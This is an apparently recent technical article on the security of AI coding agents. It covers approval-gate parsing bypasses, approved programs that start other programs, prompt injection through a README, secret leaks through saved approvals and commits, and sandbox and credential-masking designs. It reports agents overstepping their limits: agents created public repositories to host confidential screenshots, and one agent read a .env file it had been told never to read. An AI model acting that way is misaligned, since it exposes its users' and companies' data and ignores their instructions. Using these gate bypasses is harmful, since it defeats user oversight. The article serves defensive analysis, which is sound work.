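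Mistral Vibe had a parsing mismatch earlier in the year. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that the agent's parser detected only a harmless, allowed command while Bash also ran a hidden one. Mistral fixed this on 12 September in version 2.25.4 and published the advisory a month later. Li tested version 3.1.4, so the fault in tree-sitter-bash is separate. New mismatches are likely as long as one program checks the text and another interprets it, even if vendors keep fixing individual ones.

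Codex CLI avoids most of these mismatches by not interpreting complicated lines. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. It then checks each command and applies the strictest result. Codex treats a line with variables, substitutions or redirections as a single unit, so a rule for an ordinary program doesn't match it. Codex allowed 2.1% of the 968 adversarial commands, but it also didn't approve 37 of 161 harmless ones, more than any other agent.

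### Approved programs that do more than read

Better parsing doesn't help when an approved program can do more than its approver expected. Trail of Bits demonstrated this in October 2025 on three popular agents, which it did not name because it was still disclosing the flaws to the vendors. A single prompt was enough to make each agent run code without the user's approval.

One agent could run a project's unit tests without asking, and the test program had an option to start another program. Another agent blocked the best-known options of this kind and asked before creating a file. The researchers got past it by using one approved program to write a file and a second to execute it. In the third agent, the model supplied only a search term and the harness built the command, but the search program could parse the term as an option.

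Trail of Bits notes that most such agents start approved programs without a shell. Passing arguments as a list doesn't stop these attacks, because the program itself treats part of the text as an instruction. Filtering the arguments is hard because common tools have hundreds of options between them. Trail of Bits calls allowlists without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". It prefers separate handlers that check the input for each tool, and considers a sandbox even better.

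Li measured how widespread the problem is with 55 cases that use only programs the read-only policy allows. In 18 of them, the approved program starts another one. The table compares the results with those for the 968 adversarial commands, and with how often each checker declined to approve a harmless command that only reads:

| Agent | Adversarial commands allowed | Utility cases allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands not approved (of 161) |
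|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 47 | 3 |
| Cline | 42.7% | 44 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 41 | 4 |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 41 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 41 | 6 |
| Codex CLI | 2.1% | 39 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 20 | 28 |
| Continue | 2.5% | 9 | 18 |

(Cline's last figure comes from a different check, which also allowed 219 of 316 commands that do more than read.)

Codex CLI and Gemini CLI stopped nearly all the adversarial commands but allowed most of the utility cases, because a rule that matches the start of a command ignores the rest. Mistral Vibe, whose developers had written special checks for 15 programs, still allowed 20 cases, seven of which started another program. Other vendors could list permitted arguments instead, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in 2025, though this would require working out which options of each program are safe.

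These rates are for commands chosen to cause trouble. *ParseGap* also replays 60 records of agents working on real software projects, and most checkers did much better on those. Codex CLI allowed 342 commands, and nine of them broke the read-only policy. Li excuses five as routine housekeeping by the programs themselves. The other four edited a file in place, which one more deny rule would have prevented. The figures for Gemini CLI and Roo Code are almost the same. OpenCode allowed 74 violations in 542 commands, mostly because it let the agent write text to files. So a decent checker rarely allows a write it shouldn't when nobody is manipulating the agent, but the gaps are much more useful to an attacker who can choose the command.

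### Codex CLI's allow rules and its sandbox

When Li ran the 55 utility cases inside Codex CLI's read-only sandbox, none left a lasting change to a file. With allow rules added for the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 could have their forbidden effects even though read-only mode was still selected, because Codex runs a line without the sandbox when every command in it matches an allow rule.

The figure of 39 combines two results: those cases matched the allow rules, and they had forbidden effects in Bash without a sandbox. Li confirmed the behaviour in live sessions by running five commands on each of two models. Codex didn't start a sandbox for any of the ten runs, and in some of them an approved program started another program that the user had explicitly forbidden. A user who adds rules for apparently harmless programs can therefore have less protection than a user who adds none.

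*ParseGap* counts this as a defect, but OpenAI had documented it. In May 2026, OpenAI described rules as a way to control which commands run outside the sandbox, and defined "allow" as running a command there without a prompt. OpenAI (2026) lets its own engineers' agents run common, harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those for viewing pull requests on GitHub and inspecting software on a server cluster, both of which need a network connection. When a task needs an exception, OpenAI suggests a rule for particular commands rather than broader access, which is safer than opening the sandbox for everything the agent does.

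Li still has a good case, because many users will never read that definition. Codex can propose a rule when it asks for approval. According to OpenAI, if the user adds a command to the allow list in the terminal, Codex saves a rule so that later runs can skip the prompt. A user who accepts a proposed rule is probably thinking about the prompt, not the sandbox. Cursor's Auto-review works the same way.

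OpenAI could separate permission to skip the prompt from permission to run outside the sandbox, so that an allow rule would leave the sandbox on unless the user also agreed to turn it off. Until then, it makes sense to write allow rules only for commands that can't work inside the sandbox. Programs that read local files usually can, so allow rules for them have little benefit.

Codex also has a mode that lets the agent change the project. In this mode, the sandbox stopped all 968 adversarial commands from writing outside the project and protected Git's internal files. The sandbox permits ordinary changes inside the project by design, so the user depends on a separate check to flag dangerous commands. That check passed 954 of the 968 as safe. An agent in this mode could therefore delete a developer's unsaved work without asking, although it couldn't change files elsewhere on the disk.

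Codex had another fault that no approval gate could catch. When Codex started in an untrusted project, it called Git, which ran a program specified in the project's Git configuration. This happened outside the sandbox and before the model had done anything. In September, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) had reported eight Git configuration flaws in seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched at the time.

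### From checkers to working agents

A flaw in a checker matters only if a model can be led to issue a command that exploits it, so Li ran the eight complete agents with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. All 16 combinations produced at least one forbidden effect. In 14 of them, the user had set up restrictions. In the other two, both using Continue, the effects came from the agent's default of allowing shell commands when no user is present.

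With restrictions in place, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek's model, mostly because DeepSeek's model declined to run anything in some trials. Only Qwen Code's gate blocked a command exactly as Li had prepared it. It recognised the command as a file edit and blocked it with both models. All 56 control trials, including those with plainly forbidden commands, had the expected result, which shows that the gates were on throughout.

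The prompt in these trials asked the model directly to run the command, so *ParseGap* doesn't present the rates as an attacker's chances of success. A smaller experiment put the instruction in a project's README file instead. With GPT-5.6 Luna, all four attempts on OpenCode and all five on Roo Code succeeded. With DeepSeek's model, two of four succeeded on OpenCode and one of five on Roo Code. The choice of model evidently makes a large difference, but a user who relies on that choice has no protection if the model is deceived.

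### Why Continue did better in an earlier test

Continue had looked much safer in *GuardFall*, a report dated 30 June 2026, for which the security company Adversa AI tested eleven popular open-source agents with five classes of disguised or indirect command. Four rely on Bash changing or interpreting text after the guard has read it, and the fifth uses programs that do damage through their arguments. By Adversa's count, only Continue withstood the attacks.

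The other ten failed in different ways. Hermes Agent, OpenCode and Goose compared patterns with the unprocessed text and let almost everything through, including all 16 cases for OpenCode and 22 of 23 for Goose. Roo Code and an optional checker in Cline first split the text into words, much as Bash does. Roo Code missed four of 18 cases, and the Cline checker missed two of 13. Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no automatic check by default and left the decision to the user. OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a container, but users could switch to a local mode without one.

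None of Adversa AI's 21 bypass cases ran in Continue without permission. Continue's checker splits the command text into words and examines commands inside substitutions. It prompts the user if it finds a variable or if the output goes to a shell or another interpreter. It refuses to run a fixed list of destructive commands, even if the user has allowed them. Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could copy this design in two days.

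The count slightly favors Continue. Adversa marks OpenHands and SWE-agent down for an optional mode that removes their protection, but Continue's command-line version also has an automatic mode that skips permission requests. In that mode, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, and Continue blocked only those on its fixed list of destructive commands. In their ordinary modes, the two container-based agents also kept destructive commands away from the user's machine.

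*ParseGap* found more gaps in Continue than Adversa did, partly because Li applied a stricter standard. Adversa mainly tested whether destructive commands could get past the guard. Li counted any lasting change to a file as a breach of the read-only policy, so a program that saves its results to a file breaks the policy even if it destroys nothing. Li also tried far more commands and found a parsing fault that Adversa's cases had not revealed.

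The utility cases were expected, however, because Adversa AI had already acknowledged that Continue did not cover substitutions inside quoted text or the many programs that become dangerous with particular arguments. Continue still allowed the fewest utility cases of any agent Li tested, nine, so it was relatively strong in both studies.

Such rates depend heavily on the choice of commands. Roo Code missed 22% of the cases in GuardFall and 46% of the adversarial commands in *ParseGap*. Its last version came out in May, so both studies probably tested nearly the same code. The percentages are useful for comparing agents within one study, but they don't give the probability that an attack will work.

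Continue's caution also extends to harmless steps. In the replay of real work, it did not approve 384 of 564 steps that only read something, or about two in three. Adversa AI notes that even an ordinary reference to the user's home directory causes a prompt, and that such friction leads people to turn on automatic modes. Frequent prompts for harmless steps may also add to the approval fatigue that Anthropic described.

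### Counting the public advisories

Li also counted public advisories about bypassing the approval of shell commands and found 171 from July 2025 to October 2026, more than ten a month. OpenClaw accounted for 113 of them. Ten better-established products, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, accounted for the other 58.

A vendor that reports its flaws openly will look worse in these numbers than one that fixes them quietly, so the ranking doesn't show that OpenClaw is the least safe agent. Its maintainers published separate advisories for many of the small gaps in their list of forbidden variables, while Anthropic, Google and GitHub published none for the Comment and Control attack. The total is more informative than the ranking, but it leaves out any flaws that vendors didn't disclose.

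### Untested leaks and unfinished repairs

*ParseGap* doesn't test whether a gate protects secrets. Li excludes reading files outside the project and treats the inherited environment as trusted. The read-only policy allows a program that only prints environment variables. A gate could therefore block every command in the study and still let an agent read a key and post it in a public comment. The results relate to leaks only indirectly, because a command that can start any program can start one that sends data elsewhere.

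Neither study tested Claude Code or Cursor. Adversa covered only open-source agents, and Li left out closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. Li's tests ran on Linux and Adversa's live attacks ran on macOS, so Windows shells remain untested. Li wrote the test commands and also designed a competing gate, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests with their own commands. That will be easier once Li publishes the complete test cases, which are being withheld while vendors work on fixes.

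Li reported the new flaws privately on 22 November 2026 to OpenAI, Google, Mistral, the maintainers of tree-sitter-bash, and the Qwen Code, OpenCode and Cline projects. The details are due to become public after 90 days, on 20 February 2027. *ParseGap*, written soon after the reports, records no replies or fixes. Until a vendor's release notes list a fix, users should assume the flaw is still there and keep the sandbox on, even for approved commands.

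Two of the eight projects, Roo Code and Continue, are unlikely to fix anything because their developers had archived them before Li's report arrived. According to dev.co, a software directory, Continue's last release came out on 19 June, eleven days before Adversa recommended it as a model for others. Cornelißen reports that Roo Code's developers archived it on 16 May, and that every version has a separate approval flaw, made public in October and rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. People can still install and run Roo Code, so Cornelißen advises them to switch to an agent that is still maintained.

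## Secrets published through actions the agent was allowed to take

Even a gate that parsed every command exactly as Bash does could approve one that publishes a company's data. In four cases reported between September and November 2026, the agents were doing ordinary work with access their users had given them, and there was no parsing fault or attacker steering them. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that US agencies such as CISA and NIST define an insider threat by access, not intent. By that definition, an agent that holds its user's logins is an insider, even if its task is harmless.

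### Passwords in Claude Code's saved approvals

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, one of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". This answer can add an allow rule to a file in the project, `.claude/settings.local.json`. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the rule covers only what the prompt offered, which is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes one exact command. If the exact command includes a password, the file then contains the password in plain text. An invented entry might look like this:

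```
"allow": ["Bash(PGPASSWORD=example-password psql -h staging-db)"]
```

An approved command can contain a password that the user never typed. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) describes a user who asks Claude Code to check something in a database. The model takes the password from the project's configuration and writes it into the command, and the user approves the command. Like someone who accepts a proposed rule in Codex, this user is probably thinking only about the approval prompt.

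Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub repositories for these files and published its findings in early November. It reproduced the behaviour with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so a newer model doesn't solve the problem. The cause is how the harness stores approvals. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved complete commands this way by default.

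An exact rule also saves the user little trouble, because a slightly different command needs a new approval and may add another entry. These entries accumulate, and KIberblick reports that one in ten files larger than 8 KB contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

### How the settings file reached GitHub

Anthropic's *Settings reference* distinguishes this local file from `.claude/settings.json`, which holds the project's settings and is often committed on purpose by teams. To keep the local file private, Claude Code adds its name to a list of files that Git ignores on that computer when it first creates the file in a repository. But the list has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. Claude Code also doesn't add the file to the project's own ignore list, so the protection doesn't apply when the project is copied to another computer.

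Either the agent or its user then committed the file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers that Claude often commits the file itself. This is plausible, but the co-authored commit isn't necessarily the one that added the secret. The other 566 repositories show no such sign of the agent's involvement.

### Reconciling Apiiro's counts

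Apiiro's largest figure, which Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, uses, is 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 repositories. The smaller totals in other reports cover only some of the places where Apiiro looked:

| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Different secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file | 734 |
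| Shared settings files and saved chat transcripts | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

The figure of 426 is 1,160 minus 734. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,160 secrets outside the current local files, and The Hacker News reports 734 in the older versions. InfoQ and Ganglani's *Claude Code 'Don't Ask Again' Leaked 1,122 Secrets* (2026) both give 1,122 as the number of secrets, but it is the number of current local files that contain at least one secret.

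Those 1,122 files are about 1.1% of the 104,185 copies that Apiiro found, so most users of the feature had not leaked anything through it. But the leaked secrets included 379 database passwords, 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service and the owner password of a medical-records database. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been on the main branch for at least 217 days.

Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, which would have meant logging in to other people's systems, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

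Deleting the file doesn't end the exposure, because Git keeps the old versions. Most of the 734 secrets in the second row remained exposed this way after their files were deleted. Another 211 forks carried the same secrets as the original repositories. Apiiro therefore advises developers to change every password and key the file has ever held before cleaning up the repository.

### Earlier warnings and Anthropic's response

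Users had noticed the problem long before November. In January, *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), a post on a personal blog, described finding 37 credentials among the author's own saved approvals. In the spring, *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, from the security company Lakera, reported that developers were also publishing the local file inside packages on npm's public registry. BDTechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and that 33 of those files, in 30 packages, held live credentials. Publishing a package doesn't go through Git, so Git's ignore list on the developer's computer doesn't keep the file out.

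IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code responded on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, saying that the team was considering a way to remove secrets from saved approvals.

Nobody needs the password in the settings file, so redacting it before saving the rule would prevent this leak. However, the harness compares later commands with the saved text, so if it saves a placeholder, it has to make the same replacement in each new command before comparing them. It also has to recognise the password, and while many cloud keys have a fixed format, a database password can be any string. It is simpler for the model to refer to the password by the name of an environment variable, so that neither the command nor the saved rule contains the value.

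Approving commands based on what they would do, instead of which program they name, wouldn't have helped because the database query did exactly what the user wanted. Scanning for secrets before each commit would have caught some of the passwords, but Lakera told BDTechTalks that existing scanners often miss credentials embedded in a saved command.

### Screenshots that agents published for reviewers

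When an agent changes a program's appearance, the developer often asks for before-and-after screenshots. People can drag images into a GitHub pull request in a web browser. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, could write the text of a pull request but couldn't attach an image. Many agents got round this limit by creating a public repository, putting the screenshots there and linking to them from the private pull request.

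Glow's *PixelLeak*, the original report of 29 September 2026, counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the exact number of companies as 343. An agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees published a utility company's billing records. Screenshots from a financial firm showed its internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

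Glow's researchers reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5. They asked the agent to change a colour in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. The agent worked out that GitHub wouldn't display pictures from a private repository in the pull request, because the service that fetches them doesn't log in. It also had to keep everything except the game's one page out of the project's repository, so it concluded that it had to host the pictures elsewhere and created a public repository for them. In the reasoning that Glow published, the agent considered whether the reviewers could see the pictures, but not who else could.

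The agents made the pictures public using their developers' GitHub accounts. GitHub received valid requests from logged-in users. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, where the company's security team had no reason to look.

However, the agents may not have made all of these decisions. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, an open-source program that puts images online for code reviewers. At several big companies, the agent found the program itself, but at other organisations a developer may have chosen it.

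In early July, agents at one software vendor began using such a workaround to publish screenshots. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were still weeks or months from release.

Secret scanners would have missed nearly all of this because they search text, not pictures. Text-recognition software would find a password visible in a screenshot, but a screenshot of an unreleased feature contains no string that marks it as secret. These pictures were confidential because of where they came from, which a scanner can't determine from the picture alone.

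A rule based on the command's name fails as well. A developer who lets the agent use `gh` for pull requests also lets it create public repositories, because the same program does both. A permission check based on the command's effect could treat the two actions differently, and a harness that required separate consent to publish would have prompted the developer before creating the repository. GitHub could also have removed the reason for the workaround by letting `gh` attach images to private pull requests, which would have helped even developers who approve every prompt.

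### The key that Together AI's agent committed

Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies, notified customers on 21 November 2026 of an incident involving some of the prompts they had sent in June and July (*Security event*, 2026). The company had collected samples of these prompts for testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. An AI coding agent working on xorl, one of Together AI's public GitHub repositories, then committed a credential that gave access to the private repository.

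*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent published a credential in a commit. Together AI's automatic scanner detected the credential and the company reversed the commit, but by then an outsider had used the credential to download the samples of customer prompts. Together AI says it has no reason to believe that this person passed them on, and understands that the copies no longer exist.

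The intruder searched the prompts for credentials to other services and tested whether they worked. Five were decoys that the security company Dragos had planted in about two million prompts it sent to AI services between July and November, to see who would try to use them. Together AI was still reviewing whether the samples also contained real credentials. One committed key could therefore have exposed the systems of customers whose own agents had made no mistake.

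Asking the developer for consent to publish would probably not have stopped this leak. xorl was already public and the agent had permission to work on it, so the developer would have learned nothing new from a prompt about the destination. Approval by effect has the same limit unless the gate also checks the contents of the commit. A person reviewing the changes could have spotted the key, but one line is easy to miss in a lot of code.

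Secret scanning was the right control, but it ran too late to prevent the leak because the commit had already left the developer's machine. McDaniel recommends deterministic hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, regardless of the model's output. A hook that runs before each push could block any commit that contains a credential.

Together AI now checks all pull requests for credentials. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository as soon as the agent opens it, so this check could be too late as well if it starts only then. The company has also moved towards credentials that have fewer permissions or expire sooner. It has changed its rules for using coding agents and made zero data retention the default for new accounts to store fewer prompts.

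### NordLayer's agent and the missing configuration file

The fourth case is the least certain. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an account from NordLayer, which sells security products. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer, including live passwords. According to the assistant's later output, it had leaked production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

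Udinmwen calls the event a leak but doesn't establish that the passwords reached a public page or that an outsider saw them. The agent's admission doesn't establish this either, because a model's output can call it a leak when the model prints a password in its own session, and the model can't detect who reads the password afterwards.

If the model runs on another company's servers, the harness sends that company whatever a command prints, including any passwords. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a personal blog post, treats this as a compromise even if the secrets go no further. The author's colleague had used Claude through Cursor with a written instruction never to read the project's `.env` file, but the agent read it anyway.

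Sending a password to a model provider is much less serious than publishing it, but the Together AI case shows that data stored by a provider can still be exposed. KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026) reports that Dragos found intruders at at least three such providers, none of which had known about them. Resellers between the customer and the provider had also read prompts, even where the customer had asked for zero data retention. A harness may also keep a transcript on the developer's disk, and Apiiro's count includes secrets from transcripts that ended up in public repositories.

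NordLayer, Apiiro and Glow all have a commercial interest in stories about careless agents. Apiiro's and Glow's main findings concern files on GitHub that other people could examine, but NordLayer's depends on sessions that outsiders can't see. The behaviour NordLayer describes is still believable, because Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that also searched environment variables after a login error.

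Approval by effect is the most relevant permission here. The agent needed only one setting, so a gate could allow it to read a named variable but require the user's approval before it lists them all. A gate that only distinguishes reading from writing would treat both actions alike, because listing the environment changes nothing on the machine. An effect-based gate would also have to recognise the many other programs that can read the environment, a problem it shares with denylists.

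Redacting known secrets from command output would be a useful second measure, since this agent had no reason to disguise them. It would keep the passwords away from the model provider and out of the transcript. Redaction would also apply in every session, whereas a warning to the agent may be gone by the next one.

### A separate permission to publish

Of the four leaks, the screenshot leak is the one that requiring separate consent to publish would most clearly have prevented. The harness would ask for this consent whenever an action would let new people read something, such as creating a public repository, making a private one public, releasing a package or posting on a public page. Permission to run `gh` or use the network would not be enough.

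The text of a command often doesn't show whether it publishes anything. A `git push` can look the same whether the destination is private or public, so the harness has to look up who can read it. Claude Code's auto mode already gives its classifier this information before a push or a pull request. A harness could also show it to the user, along with the files or pictures the agent wants to send. Most developers could decide whether strangers may see two screenshots, even if they couldn't judge the command that uploads them.

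Creating a public repository is rare enough that the harness can prompt for approval every time. Prompting for every comment on a public bug tracker would soon lead to approval fatigue. A reasonable compromise is to prompt once for each new destination and then let the agent keep posting there. The harness should limit that consent to the one destination, because a general "don't ask again" for publishing could spread as quickly as the software vendor's screenshot skill.

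Consent to publish to a destination doesn't cover everything the agent might send there. Together AI wanted its agent's code in a public repository, but not the key. Many of the projects in Apiiro's search were presumably public by choice, and the OpenClaw agent was filing a GitHub issue as part of its task. In such cases, the harness has to scan each post or commit for secrets before it leaves the machine. Scanning does little for screenshots, so a project whose agents handle both text and screenshots needs scanning as well as consent for each destination.

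When an agent runs unattended, the harness can refuse to publish anywhere new, and the agent can report that it couldn't attach the pictures. The reviewer then has to open the program to see the change, which is a minor inconvenience.

The refusal must also apply if the agent sends GitHub the same request through a different program. GitHub can enforce the limit itself if the agent's login lets it write only to the project's own repository.

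## Sandboxes and withheld credentials in Claude Code and Codex CLI

A sandbox works even if the approval gate misreads a command or the user approves it without looking, because the operating system limits what the command can reach. Codex CLI's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code's is off until the user types `/sandbox` or changes a setting. By default, both sandboxes let commands read most files on the computer, including files that hold keys, so a developer who wants to protect a key has to take extra steps.

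### How the operating system confines a command

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that checks what a process tries to do against a list of rules. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, an open-source program that starts a command with its own restricted view of the machine's files. According to OpenAI, Codex adds seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the Linux kernel. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks certain connections between programs on the same machine.

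*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux sandbox that combined seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files. Codex switched to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and keeps Landlock as a fallback for systems that can't run bubblewrap.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| On Windows itself | No sandbox | Separate Windows sandbox |
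| Commands can write to | Working directory, a temporary directory, any added directories | Workspace, including temporary directories |
| Commands can read | Most files | Most files |
| Network | Through a proxy with no hosts allowed at first | Off |
| If it can't enforce the limits | Runs commands without a sandbox | Refuses to run the command |

Claude Code's behaviour in the last row is risky because users who turn on the sandbox probably assume it is working. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Ubuntu's default settings have prevented bubblewrap from isolating commands since version 24.04, unless the user adds an exception. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead of continuing without the sandbox.

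Both sandboxes keep some files read-only even inside the project. In Claude Code, these include its own settings, shell startup files, and Git's configuration and hooks (programs that Git runs automatically). A command that could edit these files could grant itself permissions, or leave behind a program that later runs outside the sandbox. The protection doesn't help if the project already contained a malicious file when the user downloaded it, as with the Git configuration flaw that *ParseGap* found in Codex.

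Codex protects the whole `.git` folder, where Git stores a project's history, so an agent in the default sandbox has to ask for more access before it can commit. The extra step is a nuisance in ordinary work, but it gives someone a chance to look at a commit that contains a key. Claude Code's sandbox allows commits.

### How each product limits the network

A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy program that Claude Code runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any host on neither list, and the user can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and an approval lasts only until that command ends.

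Anthropic explains that if the user has turned permission checks off, the proxy lets commands connect to hosts that aren't on the list. The sandbox then makes up for the missing network prompts only if the user sets `strictAllowlist`, which blocks every unlisted host in every permission mode. An administrator can impose a similar limit.

Programs that ignore the proxy can't connect, even to an allowed host. This blocks `ping`, which Embrace The Red had used to send a key out through a name lookup. Most database clients fail for the same reason, so developers often have a good reason to run them outside the sandbox.

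In Codex, one line in a settings file turns on network access for commands, and that access is unrestricted unless the user also enables a separate feature called `network_proxy`. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of a sample settings file, notes that the domain rules in a permission profile apply only when this feature is on. A user who lists allowed hosts but leaves the feature off could therefore have no filtering.

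By default, both proxies also refuse an allowed hostname if it resolves to the developer's own machine. This keeps a command from using the hostname to reach a local service that requires no login.

### An installation script that looks for a key

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install an npm package that contains a malicious installation script. The script searches a settings file and an environment variable for the developer's npm login token and sends whatever it finds to its author's server. The developer approved an ordinary installation, and the text of the command was accurate.

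| Protection | What the script obtains | What reaches the author's server |
|---|---|---|
| None | The token | The token |
| File unreadable | The token, from the variable | The token |
| Variable removed | The token, from the file | The token |
| Both of these | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unknown hosts refused | The token | Nothing |

Developers often keep the same token in two places, and protecting only one copy doesn't stop this script from reading the other. Blocking connections to unknown hosts keeps the script from sending the token out, but the script can still read the token, which could end up in the session's output or in a file that the agent later commits.

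By default, the installation can't download the package in Codex, so Codex asks the user for network access. The script then gets whatever access the user approves for the installation. A user who wants the package will probably approve the request, so the file and the variable still need protection.

Claude Code's `credentials` setting lets the user list files and environment variables to protect. A `deny` entry makes a file unreadable to sandboxed commands or removes a variable before each command starts. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to deny, so turning on the sandbox does not by itself protect any credentials. A broader setting makes most of the user's files outside the working directories unreadable.

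In Codex, the user blocks access to files with a permission profile, a named set of file and network rules that is still in beta. A rule can cover a pattern, such as all files whose names end in `.env`. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a profile that blocks reading everywhere except the workspace and the system files that common tools need. But if an older setting called `sandbox_mode` appears in any loaded settings file, Codex normally uses the older sandbox settings and ignores the profile. A developer who adds a profile to an existing installation should check for `sandbox_mode` first, because otherwise the `.env` files may still be readable.

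On Linux, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts. In that case, the user sets how many folders deep it searches. Files below that depth aren't covered, so exact paths are safer for keys in known places.

### How Codex CLI filters variables

Codex can remove secrets from the environment before it starts a command. OpenAI's documentation describes these steps:

1. Codex starts with all the variables it inherited, a smaller core set, or none.
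2. An automatic filter can remove every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.
3. Codex removes any other names that the user has excluded, such as all those that begin with `AWS_`.
4. It adds any values that the user has set for commands.
5. If the user has written a list of permitted names, Codex drops everything else.

Codex used to start with the core set to avoid leaking credentials. A change to its code, *feat: change shell_environment_policy to default to inherit="all"*, made it pass on the full environment. The automatic filter therefore matters more now, but OpenAI's documents disagree about whether it is on by default. *Sample Configuration*, an older copy of the sample file, says it is on, while the newer Chinese copy says it is off.

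The setting's name adds to the confusion. It is called `ignore_default_excludes`, so `false` turns the filter on. Both copies of the sample file contain that line, and a developer who copies it gets the filter whatever the default is. Anyone else should add it:

```
[shell_environment_policy]
ignore_default_excludes = false
```

A similar filter would probably have kept the Telegram token out of the issue that the OpenClaw agent posted, if the variable's name contained the word "token". But the filter misses secrets whose variable names contain none of the three words, such as `PGPASSWORD`, which holds a password for the PostgreSQL database, and `DATABASE_URL`, which many projects use for an address that includes a password. OpenAI recommends starting with no variables or the core set and adding what a task needs, which also withholds secrets with unexpected names.

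Some commands, however, need a secret to work. If the package in the example is private, npm has to log in to download it, so the installation fails without the token.

### How Claude Code masks a credential

Claude Code can avoid this problem by giving the command a placeholder instead of removing the credential. The placeholder is a meaningless string that is different in every session. npm sends it to the registry as if it were the token. The proxy intercepts the request, checks that the registry is a permitted destination, and replaces the placeholder with the real value. The registry then receives a normal login and delivers the package.

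The malicious script gets only the placeholder. If the script tries to contact its author's server, the proxy handles the connection like any other to an unknown host. Even if the user allowed that host by mistake, the server would receive only the placeholder, which no service accepts, as long as the developer had listed the registry as the token's only destination.

For most credentials without such a list, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every allowed domain, so a domain that the developer allowed for an unrelated reason could receive the credential. Claude Code accepts masking rules only from the user, an administrator or the command line, which prevents a downloaded project from naming a new destination for someone's credential.

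Masking works only if the user turns on TLS termination, an experimental feature, because the proxy has to decrypt each request to find the placeholder. (TLS is the encryption that web connections use.) If the user forgets, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the login fails, but nothing leaks.

Files are harder to mask than variables. On Linux, a command can read a copy of the file with the placeholder in it. On macOS, Claude Code makes the file unreadable instead, so a program that logs in with it stops working. The user can also supply a pattern that identifies the secret part of a file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default. Anthropic recommends the stricter setting if the file might contain a secret that the pattern would miss.

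An agent can still use a masked credential during the session. Suppose a developer masks a GitHub token and permits it only for GitHub's API. An injected instruction can still get the agent to read a private repository or create a public one, because the proxy adds the real token to those requests too. Masking prevents the attacker from seeing the token and from using it on another computer or after the session ends. The token still needs narrow permissions, because GitHub accepts any request from the agent that the token allows.

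Masking protects a token most clearly when the command connects to a service other than the one the token is for. If a command accidentally puts the placeholder for a GitHub token in a GitHub comment, whether the real token gets posted depends on which parts of the request the proxy rewrites, and Anthropic's guide doesn't specify this. A developer who relies on masking for an agent that posts in public should test this case with a worthless token first.

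### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Several other parts of a session run outside it:

- The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead.
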